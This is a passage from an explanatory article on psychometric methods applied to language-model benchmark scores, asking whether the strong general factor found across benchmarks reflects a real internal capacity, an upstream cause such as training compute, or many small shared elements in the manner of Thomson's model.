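# Does the general factor in AI benchmark scores reflect a real capacity inside the models?

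## What is a general factor, and what would it mean for it to be real?

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that summarizes the tendency of test-takers who do well on one test to do well on others. Psychologists have studied such a factor in human scores since 1904 and call it *g*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show the same pattern. A model that scores high on one benchmark, or standard test, usually scores high on the rest. Researchers disagree about whether this pattern reflects anything inside the models, and much of the disagreement is about what the statistics can show.

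### From scores to correlations

The raw material is a score matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each cell. The benchmarks together make up a battery, and the models in the rows make up the model population. Here is an invented score matrix, in percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
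| B | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| F | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| G | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| H | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The correlation between two columns is calculated from each model's distance from the column average, which is 50 in every column. Model B is 30 points above average on knowledge and 10 above on mathematics, while Model G is 30 below and 10 below. Multiplying the two distances gives 300 for each of these models, and the products for all eight models add up to 3,200. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared distances. Each of those sums is 4,000, so the correlation is 3,200/4,000, or 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that the columns have a perfect upward linear relation, and 0 that they have no linear relation. All six pairs of columns in this table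 have a correlation of exactly 0.8.

The calculation compares models with one another, so a single model has no correlation between its mathematics and coding scores.

When every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively, psychologists call this a positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the definition to language models and also requires each correlation to be based on at least five models.

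### Components and factors

Principal component analysis finds the weighted total of the columns that varies most across the models. The analyst first rescales each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so four benchmarks have a total variance of 4. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, and the variance of the best weighted total is the first eigenvalue of the correlation table. In the example, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, so all four get equal weights of 0.5. The eigenvalue is then 1 + 3(0.8) = 3.4, because each benchmark has a correlation of 1 with itself and 0.8 with each of the other three. The variance explained is the share of the total variance that the component accounts for, which here is 3.4/4, or 85%. Three further components divide the remaining 15% equally.

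Factor analysis treats each rescaled benchmark score as a loading times the factor, plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. In a one-factor model, the loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. The model assumes that the remainders are unrelated to each other, so anything two benchmarks have in common must come through the factor, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. If every correlation between benchmarks is 0.8 and all the loadings are equal, each loading is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

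The first principal component includes some of the variation specific to each benchmark, which the general factor leaves out. If *k* benchmarks all correlate at *r*, the component explains *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of the variance and the factor explains *r*. For four benchmarks correlated at 0.8, the gap is small, with the component explaining 85% and the factor 80%. At a correlation of 0.3, the figures are 47.5% and 30%, and with no correlation the component still explains 25%. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable, and a component's percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks.

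The word "loading" can mislead in a similar way. Krakauer uses it for the weights in the component, which shrink as more benchmarks are added because their squares must sum to 1. In the example, each benchmark has a weight of 0.5 but a correlation of 0.92 with the component. A reader who mistook the 0.5 for a correlation would think the general factor is much weaker than it is.

The methods also differ in their assumptions. A factor in the strict sense is a hypothesis. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), a comment on human testing, describes the factor model as positing a common cause that should have its own identity, perhaps a biological one. A principal component is only a weighted total whose structure comes entirely from the data, so it doesn't explain them. In practice the distinction is less clear, because software will fit the factor equation and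 return loadings whether or not a common cause exists.

### Noise, narrower factors and total scores

Any table yields a first component, even a table of random numbers, so analysts need a way to tell structure from chance. One old rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. This rule is lenient, because the eigenvalues average exactly 1 and the largest will exceed that unless every correlation is exactly zero. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, is stricter. In the version Krakauer uses, the analyst shuffles the data to break the link between a model's scores on different benchmarks, then recomputes the eigenvalues. After repeating this many times, the analyst keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the shuffled tables. The threshold is higher when there are few models, because chance correlations run large in small samples.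 A component that passes is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the test does not show what causes the correlations.

Unlike the invented battery, a real one may include tests, such as two coding benchmarks, that correlate more strongly with each other than the general factor can account for. The extra correlation is attributed to a group factor, which only some tests in the battery share. Analysts fit group factors together with a general factor in two main ways. In a hierarchical model, the general factor acts on the group factors, which act on the tests. In a bifactor model, each test depends directly on the general factor and on one narrower factor unrelated to it. The choice of model affects how useful narrower ability scores appear. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes two camps in school psychology.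 The camp that prefers bifactor models finds these scores of almost no use once *g* is taken into account, while the camp that prefers hierarchical models finds some of them useful for predicting achievement in particular subjects.

Model fit often cannot decide such questions. *Sex/gender differences in general cognitive abilities* fitted several factor models to scores on the Leiter-3, a nonverbal intelligence test. A single factor fitted poorly. A hierarchical model with *g* above three group factors fitted very well, and a bifactor model did no better (p = 0.905). But with only three group factors, the hierarchical model has exactly the same fit as a model with three correlated factors and no *g*, so fit cannot show whether there is a general factor above the three.

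Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in a *total* score that is due to the general factor. To calculate it, the analyst adds up the general loadings, squares the sum, and divides by the variance of the total. Suppose two coding and two knowledge benchmarks each load 0.8 on the general factor and 0.4 on their own group factor. The general loadings sum to 3.2, which squares to 10.24. The variance of the total is 12.32, so omega hierarchical is 0.83, or 83%. The general factor explains only 64% of the variance in the individual benchmarks. The share is higher for the total because what the scores have in common accumulates when they are added, while the parts specific to each benchmark tend to cancel. For the table of eight models, omega hierarchical is 94%, a third percentage from the same scores.

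### Spearman's finding and the two senses of *g*

The English psychologist Charles Spearman found the positive manifold in schoolchildren. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he correlated the ranks of 22 boys at a preparatory school who were learning music in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two close tones apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. A subject that correlated strongly with one of the others also tended to correlate strongly with the rest, as one should see if every correlation is a product of two loadings. A one-factor model of the table gives classics a loading of 0.96 and music 0.65. Their product is 0.62, close to the 0.63 Spearman observed. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental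 function (or group of functions)", but left its nature open. The sample was small, but the pattern has held up in other populations. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations among eleven tests were positive in a sample of 217 Ecuadorian adults.

The name *g* now refers to two different things. One is a statistical regularity, the dimension found by analysing a set of positively correlated tests. Krakauer calls this psychometric *g* and separates it from psychological *g*, a causal entity that would explain why the tests correlate. Almost nobody disputes that psychometric *g* exists. McGrew and colleagues compare it to a car engine's horsepower, which results from fuel, ignition, cooling and other systems working together. Horsepower can be measured and is useful for prediction, but it is not a part of the engine. *Intelligence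 Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* compares *g* to the Dow Jones index, which results from economic activity and does not drive it. Psychologists have developed several accounts of human test scores in which *g* is only an index of this kind.

### Five claims

People who infer from benchmark scores that AI models have general intelligence are making five claims at once:

1. All the correlations between benchmarks are positive.
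2. One factor summarises them.
3. One cause produces them.
4. The cause lies inside each model.
5. It is intelligence as humans have it.

Anyone with the score matrix can check the first two claims, but checking the third or any later claim takes more than the matrix. The table of eight models shows why. Every model starts at 50 on all four benchmarks. Models A to D then gain 20 points on every benchmark, and models E to H lose 20. Finally, each score goes up or down by 10 points, in a pattern that leaves these adjustments unrelated to each other from one benchmark to the next. The 20-point shift is a common cause by construction, so the third claim happens to be true here.

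The correlations would be 0.8 whether the 20 points came from an internal capacity or an upstream cause. An internal capacity is a property of a single model that takes part in producing its answers on many different tasks, such as a reasoning process that works well in models A to D and badly in the others. An upstream cause is something outside the finished model that raises many of its scores, such as training compute, data or developer effort. For example, models A to D might have been trained with ten times as much computing power, which improved four unrelated skills by similar amounts.

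Krakauer makes a related distinction between a mechanistic G, which comes from a shared mechanism such as the transformer architecture (the network design that nearly all language models use), and a statistical G, which comes from shared training text or from later models being better. The distinction is useful, but the architecture example needs care. Correlations arise from differences between models, so a design that all of them share equally cannot by itself explain why some models outscore others across benchmarks.

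*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) examines whether a cause of differences *between* test-takers is also a cause *within* each of them. It partly supports realism about *g*. An analyst who estimates someone's position on a factor, and admits that the estimate could be wrong, has already assumed that a true position exists. It is also reasonable to say that differences in position cause differences in scores between groups of people. But the factor model does not describe how any one person arrives at an answer. On the paper's analysis, saying that Einstein would have scored lower with the intelligence of a fruit fly compares humans with fruit flies and reveals nothing about how Einstein's mind worked. Height is different, because we can make one person taller, for example with platform shoes, and this has the same effect on reaching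 a high shelf as swapping in a taller person. Borsboom and colleagues argue that this equivalence has not been shown for intelligence, and that factor analyses across people cannot show it.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, extends this point in reply to Weinberger's argument that any cause in a population must be a cause in at least some of its members. A factor score only locates someone relative to a population. On the usual scale, a score of 1 means that 84% of people score lower, and it can drop to 0 because the person changed or because everybody else improved. The same is true of models. Model C averages 65, above the mean of 50 for the eight models in the table. Removing E, F, G and H raises the mean to 70, which puts C below average even though its parameters have not changed. Borsboom does not recommend the purely comparative reading, and thinks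 it fits badly with the search for genes or brain areas behind *g*. He argues only that a causal factor model does not require anyone to look inside the individual. That seems right, and it means the fourth claim needs a different kind of evidence from the third.

### What should happen when a model changes

That evidence is hard to get for people but easier to get for language models, because a researcher can copy a model whose parameters are available, alter the copy, and run the whole battery of tests again.

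If the general factor is an internal capacity, weakening that capacity in one finished model should lower its scores on many benchmarks, with the largest drops, other things equal, on those that load most heavily on the factor. Strengthening it should raise scores even on tasks that nobody targeted. Theorists of human *g* expect the same. According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a standard adult intelligence test, the theory of general intelligence treats *g* as something within the person whose benefits transfer across tasks. McGrew and colleagues conclude that, on this theory, anyone who wants to improve intellectual functioning would have to work on *g* itself, and they note that attempts to do so have mostly failed.

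If there is only an upstream cause, using more compute or better data before training should raise many of the resulting model's scores. But the trained model would have no common part to adjust, so an edit should affect only the tasks that rely on whatever the researcher edited. The index reading implies the same for a trained model. Raising its coding score by ten points would raise its average over four benchmarks by 2.5 points without changing its mathematics score.

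An upstream cause and an internal capacity can coexist, since extra compute might raise scores by building a capacity that many tasks use. A correlation between compute and the general factor is therefore consistent with such a capacity but does not establish that it exists.

It would also not be enough to show that damaging a component lowers scores on many tasks. Scrambling the step that converts text into the numerical units a model processes would make every benchmark score collapse, but nobody would conclude that this step is why Model A outscores Model H. Every task needs it, and it may be identical in both models. A serious candidate for the general factor has to contribute to performance on many tasks within one model and vary between models in a way that matches their positions on the factor.

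## How strong is the general factor in model scores?

Estimates of the share of variance in model scores that a general factor explains range from 54% to 90%. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), the study that most closely follows the methods of human intelligence research, reports a figure within that range. It uses scores from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

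### 591 models and twelve tests

The leaderboard had 3,862 entries, but far fewer were independent. Anyone could fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new data) or merge two and submit the result, so many entries descended from the same base model. Near-copies get near-identical scores on every test, which can inflate the correlations between tests. Ilić and Gignac tried three rules for removing near-copies, which left 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. The strictest rule removed 85% of the leaderboard.

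The twelve tests covered four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with correlations ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in the test scores and 94% of the variance in the total score (an omega hierarchical of 0.94). A composite of algebra and statistics questions had the highest loading, which fits human studies, where arithmetic is often among the best indicators of *g*. The correlation of 0.99 means that two of the tests ranked the models almost identically, so the battery was a little narrower than one with twelve distinct tests.

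The authors had more trouble finding the structure behind these numbers. They had planned a model with the four abilities as separate factors, but it produced some negative variances. A variance is an average of squared distances and cannot be negative. A result like this often means that a model has more separate factors than the data can support. Models with one factor and with two factors fitted poorly. The authors settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing, and even this needed three correlated residuals. A correlated residual allows two tests to share something that none of the factors explains. Each one improves the fit, but if analysts add it because an earlier model failed, part of the improvement may come from chance features of the sample. The claim that AI models' abilities consist of one general factor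 and one narrower one is therefore less secure than the high correlations between tests, which don't depend on these modeling choices.

The researchers had also dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the total on their own test. Human test developers do this routinely, because a question that strong candidates get wrong more often than weak ones is probably flawed. But the researchers wanted to find out whether success on one thing goes with success on another, and they dropped questions where it did not. Suppose stronger models do better on 80 questions of a test and worse on the other 20. Those 20 cancel part of the stronger models' advantage. Without them, the test tracks general strength more closely and correlates more with any other test that does the same. However, the filter compares a question only with its own test, so it cannot create a correlation between two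 tests that have nothing in common. It may have made a strong factor look stronger, but it is unlikely to account for a mean correlation of 0.73.

Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a network). Scores on the factor rose most steeply between 100 million and 10 billion parameters and more slowly above that. The authors connect this slowdown with evidence that larger models also need more training data. Size leaves more than two thirds of the variation in the factor unexplained. For most of the models, the authors had no figures on other likely influences, such as the amount and quality of training text. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or acquired achievement.

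### Higher figures from narrower batteries

An earlier analysis of the same leaderboard, Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), gave a much higher figure. It used all 1,232 models listed at the time, including near-copies. The mean correlation was 0.84, and a single factor explained 85% of the variance. A second factor raised the total only to 87%.

Of the 60 tests Ilić started with, 57 were subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers fields from philosophy to virology. Ilić then kept only the tests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, since a model that guesses among four options gets about 25%. That left 22 tests, 19 of them MMLU subjects. Removing the other tests is defensible because guessing adds noise, but it also tends to remove the tests with the lowest correlations. The loadings suggest that a broader battery would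 have lowered the figure. Marketing loaded 0.98 and world religions 0.97, while college mathematics loaded 0.74. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, loaded only 0.57, so the factor explains about a third of the variance in its scores.

Ilić also checked whether the factor depends on the choice of tests. He drew two non-overlapping batteries of ten tests at random, scored every model on the factor from each, and repeated this 100 times. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 on average. In human research, this would be good evidence that different batteries measure the same *g*. It is weaker evidence here, because both batteries came mostly from MMLU. The figure was also 85% in a separate sample of 88 models on GLUE, an older suite of ten language-understanding tests, although two of those tests are versions of the same task.

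Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed later snapshots of the leaderboard, covering 3,792 models on the six benchmarks of the first version and 1,543 models on the six harder, more varied benchmarks that replaced them. Based on the average squared loadings in his published tables, the general factor explains 77% of the variance in the old set and 59% in the new one, or 54% after a correction for guessing. With that correction, two broad collections of tasks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, loaded above 0.95, while tests of following formatting instructions, competition mathematics and reasoning over long stories all loaded below 0.6. The comparison isn't clean, since the models and the scale of the scores also changed, but one would expect a drop with more varied benchmarks.

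A single factor did not fit well, despite the high loadings. On the old battery, a standard measure of misfit that should stay below 0.08 was 0.304. Federiakin then added correlated residuals one at a time, each time choosing the one expected to improve the fit most. The first two made sense. MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, had a residual correlation of 0.40, probably because MMLU also contains mathematics. TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completions, had a residual correlation of −0.56. A third addition produced a negative variance, and the old battery never reached an acceptable fit. The new battery reached one after four or five additions.

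Ilić reported that his single-factor model fit well, but he used a measure based on the average size of the leftover correlations. Federiakin's badly fitting model also looked acceptable on a measure of that kind. A stricter measure can give a different result because loadings near 1 leave very little unexplained variance, so even small leftover correlations count as serious misfit. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with poor fit, but the poor fit means that these benchmarks have more in common than the general factor.

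### One factor or three?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that model abilities are not monolithic. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad benchmark suite, and extracted three correlated factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or about 82% together. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, but a few correlations were slightly negative, so the scores did not strictly form a positive manifold, in which all correlations are positive.

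Their best evidence against a single ability comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). If both scores depended only on one ability, a change that raised one should not lower the other.

The sample of 29 models was very small for this kind of analysis, and the factor model fitted poorly, with a misfit of 0.26 on a measure that should be below 0.08. Burnell and colleagues expected this and ran a second analysis using a Bayesian method, which works better with small samples. It produced much the same factors. But both analyses used the same 29 models, and the published factor scores depend heavily on a few of them. On reasoning, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78%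 of the squared deviations on the reasoning factor. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and accounts for 56% of the squared deviations. It's hard to know whether the three factors would still appear without these three models.

The data are also consistent with a strong general factor. The first principal component always explains at least as much variance as an equally weighted total. For 27 tasks with a mean correlation of 0.56, it therefore explains at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27 of the variance, or 58%, which is close to the figure from Federiakin's newer battery. A study can have a first component of this size and still report three factors of moderate size, because analysts who extract several factors usually rotate them, which spreads the variance more evenly across factors.

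Rotation describes the same factors along different axes, usually chosen so that each test loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest. For example, two coding benchmarks and two knowledge benchmarks might all load 0.8 on a general factor, while on a second factor the coding benchmarks load 0.4 and the knowledge benchmarks −0.4. The general factor then explains 64% of the variance and the second factor 16%. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the coding benchmarks load 0.85 on one factor and 0.28 on the other, and the loadings are reversed for the knowledge benchmarks. Each factor now explains 40%, and the general factor seems to have disappeared. Both descriptions imply a correlation of 0.80 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.48 between benchmarks of different kinds, so no score matrix can be used to choose between them.

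The largest of the studies, Huang and Gu's *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), analyzed individual questions instead of benchmark totals. Its data are the right and wrong answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions, drawn from the same six benchmarks as Federiakin's old battery. In its statistical model, each question has an easiness and three loadings, one for each factor, and a logistic curve converts an AI model's position on the three factors into its probability of answering correctly. Questions from GSM8K dominated one factor, which Huang and Gu call quantitative reasoning. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, dominated the second, procedural commonsense. TruthfulQA dominated the third, misconception resistance.

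These labels are plausible, but the analysis could not have found a single general factor. Huang and Gu chose three factors because that solution was stable across random splits of the data and easy to interpret. They then applied Varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and spreads the shared variance among them. Ilić avoided rotations of this kind because they make it mathematically impossible to extract *g*. More usefully here, Huang and Gu also measured uncertainty by calculating the range of ranks compatible with the data for the five highest-scoring models on each factor. Every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of places. Their method tends to give wide ranges, but small differences between leading models on a factor clearly deserve little trust.

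### Why the estimates differ

Krakauer reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions predict missing scores best across 84 models and 133 benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds one dominant dimension in its benchmark data.

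| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors | Variance explained, or nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | One general, one group | 65.6% (general factor) |
| Ilić, Hugging Face | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis | One | 85% |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | Factor analysis | One | 85% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, rotated | Three | 82% (all three) |
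| Federiakin, old battery | 3,792 | 6 | One-factor model | One, plus residual correlations | 77% (from loadings) |
| Federiakin, new battery | 1,543 | 6 | One-factor model | One, plus residual correlations | 59%, or 54% corrected for guessing (from loadings) |
| Huang and Gu | 5,055 | 858 questions | Logistic factor model, rotated | Three, set by the analysts | No general factor extracted |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | One | 90% |
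| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One | 75% |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Matrix completion | Two | 131 of 133 benchmarks correlate positively with the first component |
| Epoch AI | Varies by benchmark | 39 in its index | Principal components | One dominant | Median correlation of 0.68 between subject categories |

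Ilić and Gignac, Ilić (apart from the GLUE sample), Federiakin, and Huang and Gu all used results from the same leaderboard at different dates. Their models and tests overlap heavily, so the eleven results are not all independent.

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) attributes the disagreement between one-factor and three-factor results to differences in the models and benchmarks. Rotation and the choice of how many factors to keep matter at least as much, because the first component in Burnell and colleagues' data is so large.

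The choice between components and factors probably has only a small effect on the estimated strength of the general factor. A component also counts some benchmark-specific variation, such as the errors from unusual prompt formats that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses. But with five benchmarks and a mean correlation of 0.82, as in Krakauer's data, this would add only about four percentage points to the share of variance explained if all the correlations were equal. Ilić found that models' scores from the two methods correlated at 0.99.

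Analyzing single tasks instead of benchmark totals makes a much bigger difference. *BenchScope* (2026) applies principal component analysis to the tasks within one benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, the first component explains 50.5% of the variance. In BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, it explains 16.5%. A pass or fail on one task is a noisy measurement, so the first component can be weak even among programming tasks, which ought to share a strong common factor. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of the noise, which is one reason benchmark totals correlate so highly.

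The breadth of the battery has the opposite effect. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. This gap is too small for breadth alone to explain the difference between 85% and 54%, but it is large enough to make results from a battery of 19 MMLU subjects and three other tests a poor guide to results from a mixed battery.

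The strength of the general factor also depends on how much the models vary. Ilić's sample ran from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, and models that far apart in size are likely to differ on any test that both can attempt. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* says that models separated by years also differ on almost every task, so benchmarks with long histories and few results show higher correlations.

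Missing scores can distort estimates of the general factor's strength. Ilić's data had almost none, with only 0.02% missing. At Epoch AI, each correlation uses only the models scored on both benchmarks, sometimes as few as five. With five models, an ordinary correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* fills each gap with a prediction from a few shared dimensions, which makes the completed matrix look simpler than the real one. Its check against the observed scores alone is therefore important, and in that check 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the first component.

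### The comparison with people

In human samples, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores, and the mean correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić cites similar shares of variance for animals, at about 35% in mice, 44% in bowerbirds and 47% across 62 species of primates. All the one-factor estimates for language models are higher. Burnell and colleagues, who argued against a single ability, also found a higher mean correlation than in human samples, at 0.56.

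Measurement error accounts for part of the gap between human and model correlations. The observed correlation between two tests equals their true correlation, the one error-free tests would show, multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two human tests with reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.60 would show a correlation of 0.48. Benchmarks often have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so their total scores are less noisy. But noise can't explain the whole gap. If human tests had a true mean correlation of 0.73, the figure Ilić and Gignac found for models, their reliabilities would have to be around 0.65 to produce an observed correlation of 0.48, and established intelligence tests are usually more reliable than that.

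The models' tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than human tests usually do. Ilić and Gignac note that their battery had no measures of visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed, all of which are standard in human research, and no good measure of fluid reasoning. Nearly everything in it was verbal. A human battery restricted in the same way would probably yield a stronger general factor than a full one.

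The strength of the general factor is some evidence about whether it reflects a real capacity. If models use a capacity in many tasks and differ widely in it, the factor should be strong, and a share of 15% of the variance on a reliable battery would have been hard to reconcile with that view. However, an upstream cause could produce an equally strong factor, and the share also depends on how far apart the models are. In the invented table of eight models, the common shift is 20 points and the separate adjustments are 10, so the correlation is 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8. With a common shift of 10 points, the correlation would be 0.5, about the human level, and with a shift of 40 points it would be 0.94. A single factor would explain 50%, 80% or 94% of the variance, although the common cause acts in the same way in all three cases.

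## Does a positive manifold show that there is one cause?

A single cause that raises every score will make every pair of tests correlate positively, but other arrangements of causes can do the same, so a positive manifold does not show that there is one cause. Psychologists have argued about these alternatives since 1916. The arithmetic behind the main ones is short and applies to AI models as well as to people.

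### What algebra guarantees

When every correlation in a battery is positive, every test has a positive weight on the first principal component. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns square tables of positive numbers, but it can also be shown directly. The first component is the weighted total of test scores with the largest variance, given that the squared weights sum to 1. To calculate that variance, multiply the two weights by the correlation for every pair of tests and add up the results. A pair with one positive and one negative weight reduces the variance. Making all the weights positive would turn each reduction into an increase without changing the squared weights, so the first component cannot mix positive and negative weights.

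An analyst who has already found a positive manifold therefore learns nothing new from a first component with positive weights. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Shalizi (2007) makes the same point about hierarchical models. He cites Wim Krijnen's proof that positive correlations guarantee a single higher-order factor with positive loadings on the factors below it.

The theorem does not determine how much of the variance the first component explains, so Shalizi ran a simulation. He drew the correlations among five imaginary tests at random between 0 and 1, and discarded any table that no real data could produce. Across a thousand tables, a single factor explained 47% of the variance on average, about as much as the general factor explains in human test batteries. A share near half is not very surprising, because a factor explains half the variance when every correlation is 0.5,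 the midpoint of Shalizi's range. When he drew correlations between 0 and 0.5 instead, the share fell to 29%. The percentage mostly reflects how high the correlations are, so it adds little evidence about their cause.

### A prediction that can fail

A one-factor model does make a prediction that goes beyond positive correlations. Since every correlation must equal the product of two loadings, r₁₂ × r₃₄ is the product of all four loadings for any four tests, and so is r₁₃ × r₂₄. The difference between the two products, called a tetrad difference, must be zero:

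r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = 0

The table of eight invented models passes the tetrad test, because every correlation is 0.8 and both products are 0.64. The two coding and two knowledge benchmarks from the rotation example fail it. Their correlations are 0.80 within each kind and 0.48 across kinds, so one tetrad difference is 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.48 × 0.48, or 0.41. No single factor can produce these correlations, although they are all positive and the first component explains 69% of the variance.

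Shalizi's random tables also show that a factor can explain much of the variance and still fit the data poorly. In the first table he generated, one factor explained 56% of the variance, but it implied a correlation of 0.52 between the first and fifth tests, when the actual correlation was 0.24. A statistical test decisively rejected the one-factor model.

Spearman's data came close to passing the test for a single factor, which gave him confidence in his theory. Larger and more varied batteries of human tests failed it, and psychologists responded by adding group factors, which are shared by only some of the tests. Shalizi accepts that this can be defended as a reasonable extension of the theory, but he argues that it made factor analysis better at describing correlations and almost useless for explaining them. Federiakin found that one-factor models fit AI benchmark scores poorly too.

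Nonzero tetrads rule out a single cause for everything the tests have in common, but they are compatible with a strong general cause that acts alongside narrower ones. Even zero tetrads do not establish a general cause, which was the harder problem for Spearman.

### Many small causes

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, the psychologist Thomson (1916) built a set of scores that passed Spearman's check, although he knew it contained no general factor. The score on each of his ten "tests" was the total of a group of dice, and some dice counted toward more than one test. If two totals contain n₁ and n₂ dice and have s dice in common, their correlation is s/√(n₁n₂). For example, tests with 20 and 21 dice, 5 of them shared, correlate at 5/√420, or 0.24.

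Thomson used 145 dice to make up ten tests. Of the dice, 109 counted toward only one test, and none counted toward more than five. He compared the correlations between these tests with those from a second design, in which 19 dice counted toward every test. The correlations differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers to tell the two designs apart. He then threw all 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. A value near 1 on Spearman's criterion was supposed to indicate a general factor, and Thomson's dice averaged 1.04 on one version of the criterion and 1.01 on a stricter one.

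He had arranged the shared dice by hand, so a critic could dismiss the result as a curiosity. In later work, set out in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), he let chance decide which elements each test uses. Suppose that performance depends on N small elements, which Thomson called bonds. They might be skills, pieces of knowledge or connections in the brain. They matter equally, they add up, and they vary independently from one test-taker to the next. Each test draws on a random share of them:

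1. Test 1 uses p₁N elements and Test 2 uses p₂N.
2. On average, the two tests have p₁p₂N elements in common.
3. By the dice formula, the expected correlation is p₁p₂N/√(p₁N × p₂N), which simplifies to √(p₁p₂).

This is the product of √p₁ and √p₂, so the tests behave as if they had loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ on a single factor, and the expected tetrad differences are all zero. If every test draws on 73% of the elements, every expected correlation is 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found among language models. With twelve such tests, only about 2% of the elements (0.73¹²) would be used in all twelve.

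The one-factor pattern is exact only on average, but individual cases come closer to it as the number of elements grows. Thomson worked through every possible case for a mind with six elements and tests that used five, four, three and two of them. The tetrad differences averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.20. When he doubled all these numbers, the variance of the tetrad differences fell by more than half. The variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of elements, so with thousands of elements nearly all the tetrad differences are close to zero.

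Thomson drew almost the opposite conclusion to Spearman's. He argued that if a single factor describes the scores well, the mind has very little structure, because any element can combine with any other. Structure causes departures from the one-factor pattern, for instance when verbal tests all draw on a separate pool of verbal elements. If the same reasoning holds for AI systems, the poor fit of one-factor models to their benchmark scores is a sign that some of the systems' components specialize.

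It is debatable whether Thomson really did without general ability. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that he still assumed it, but divided it among the bonds. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is a small general ability, and the share of bonds that a test uses (p) is in effect a *g* loading. This argument has some merit, because in Thomson's model the correlation between a test and the total of all N bonds is pN/√(pN × N), or √p, which is the same as the test's loading. The general factor therefore corresponds to something definite, the combined quality of all the bonds. But no single bond is responsible for it, and nobody could raise all the scores by improving just one.

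### Abilities that help each other grow

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they use some of the same elements. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed that abilities with nothing in common can also become correlated if each helps the others develop. For example, better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They called this mutualism, the term in ecology for a relationship between species that benefit each other.

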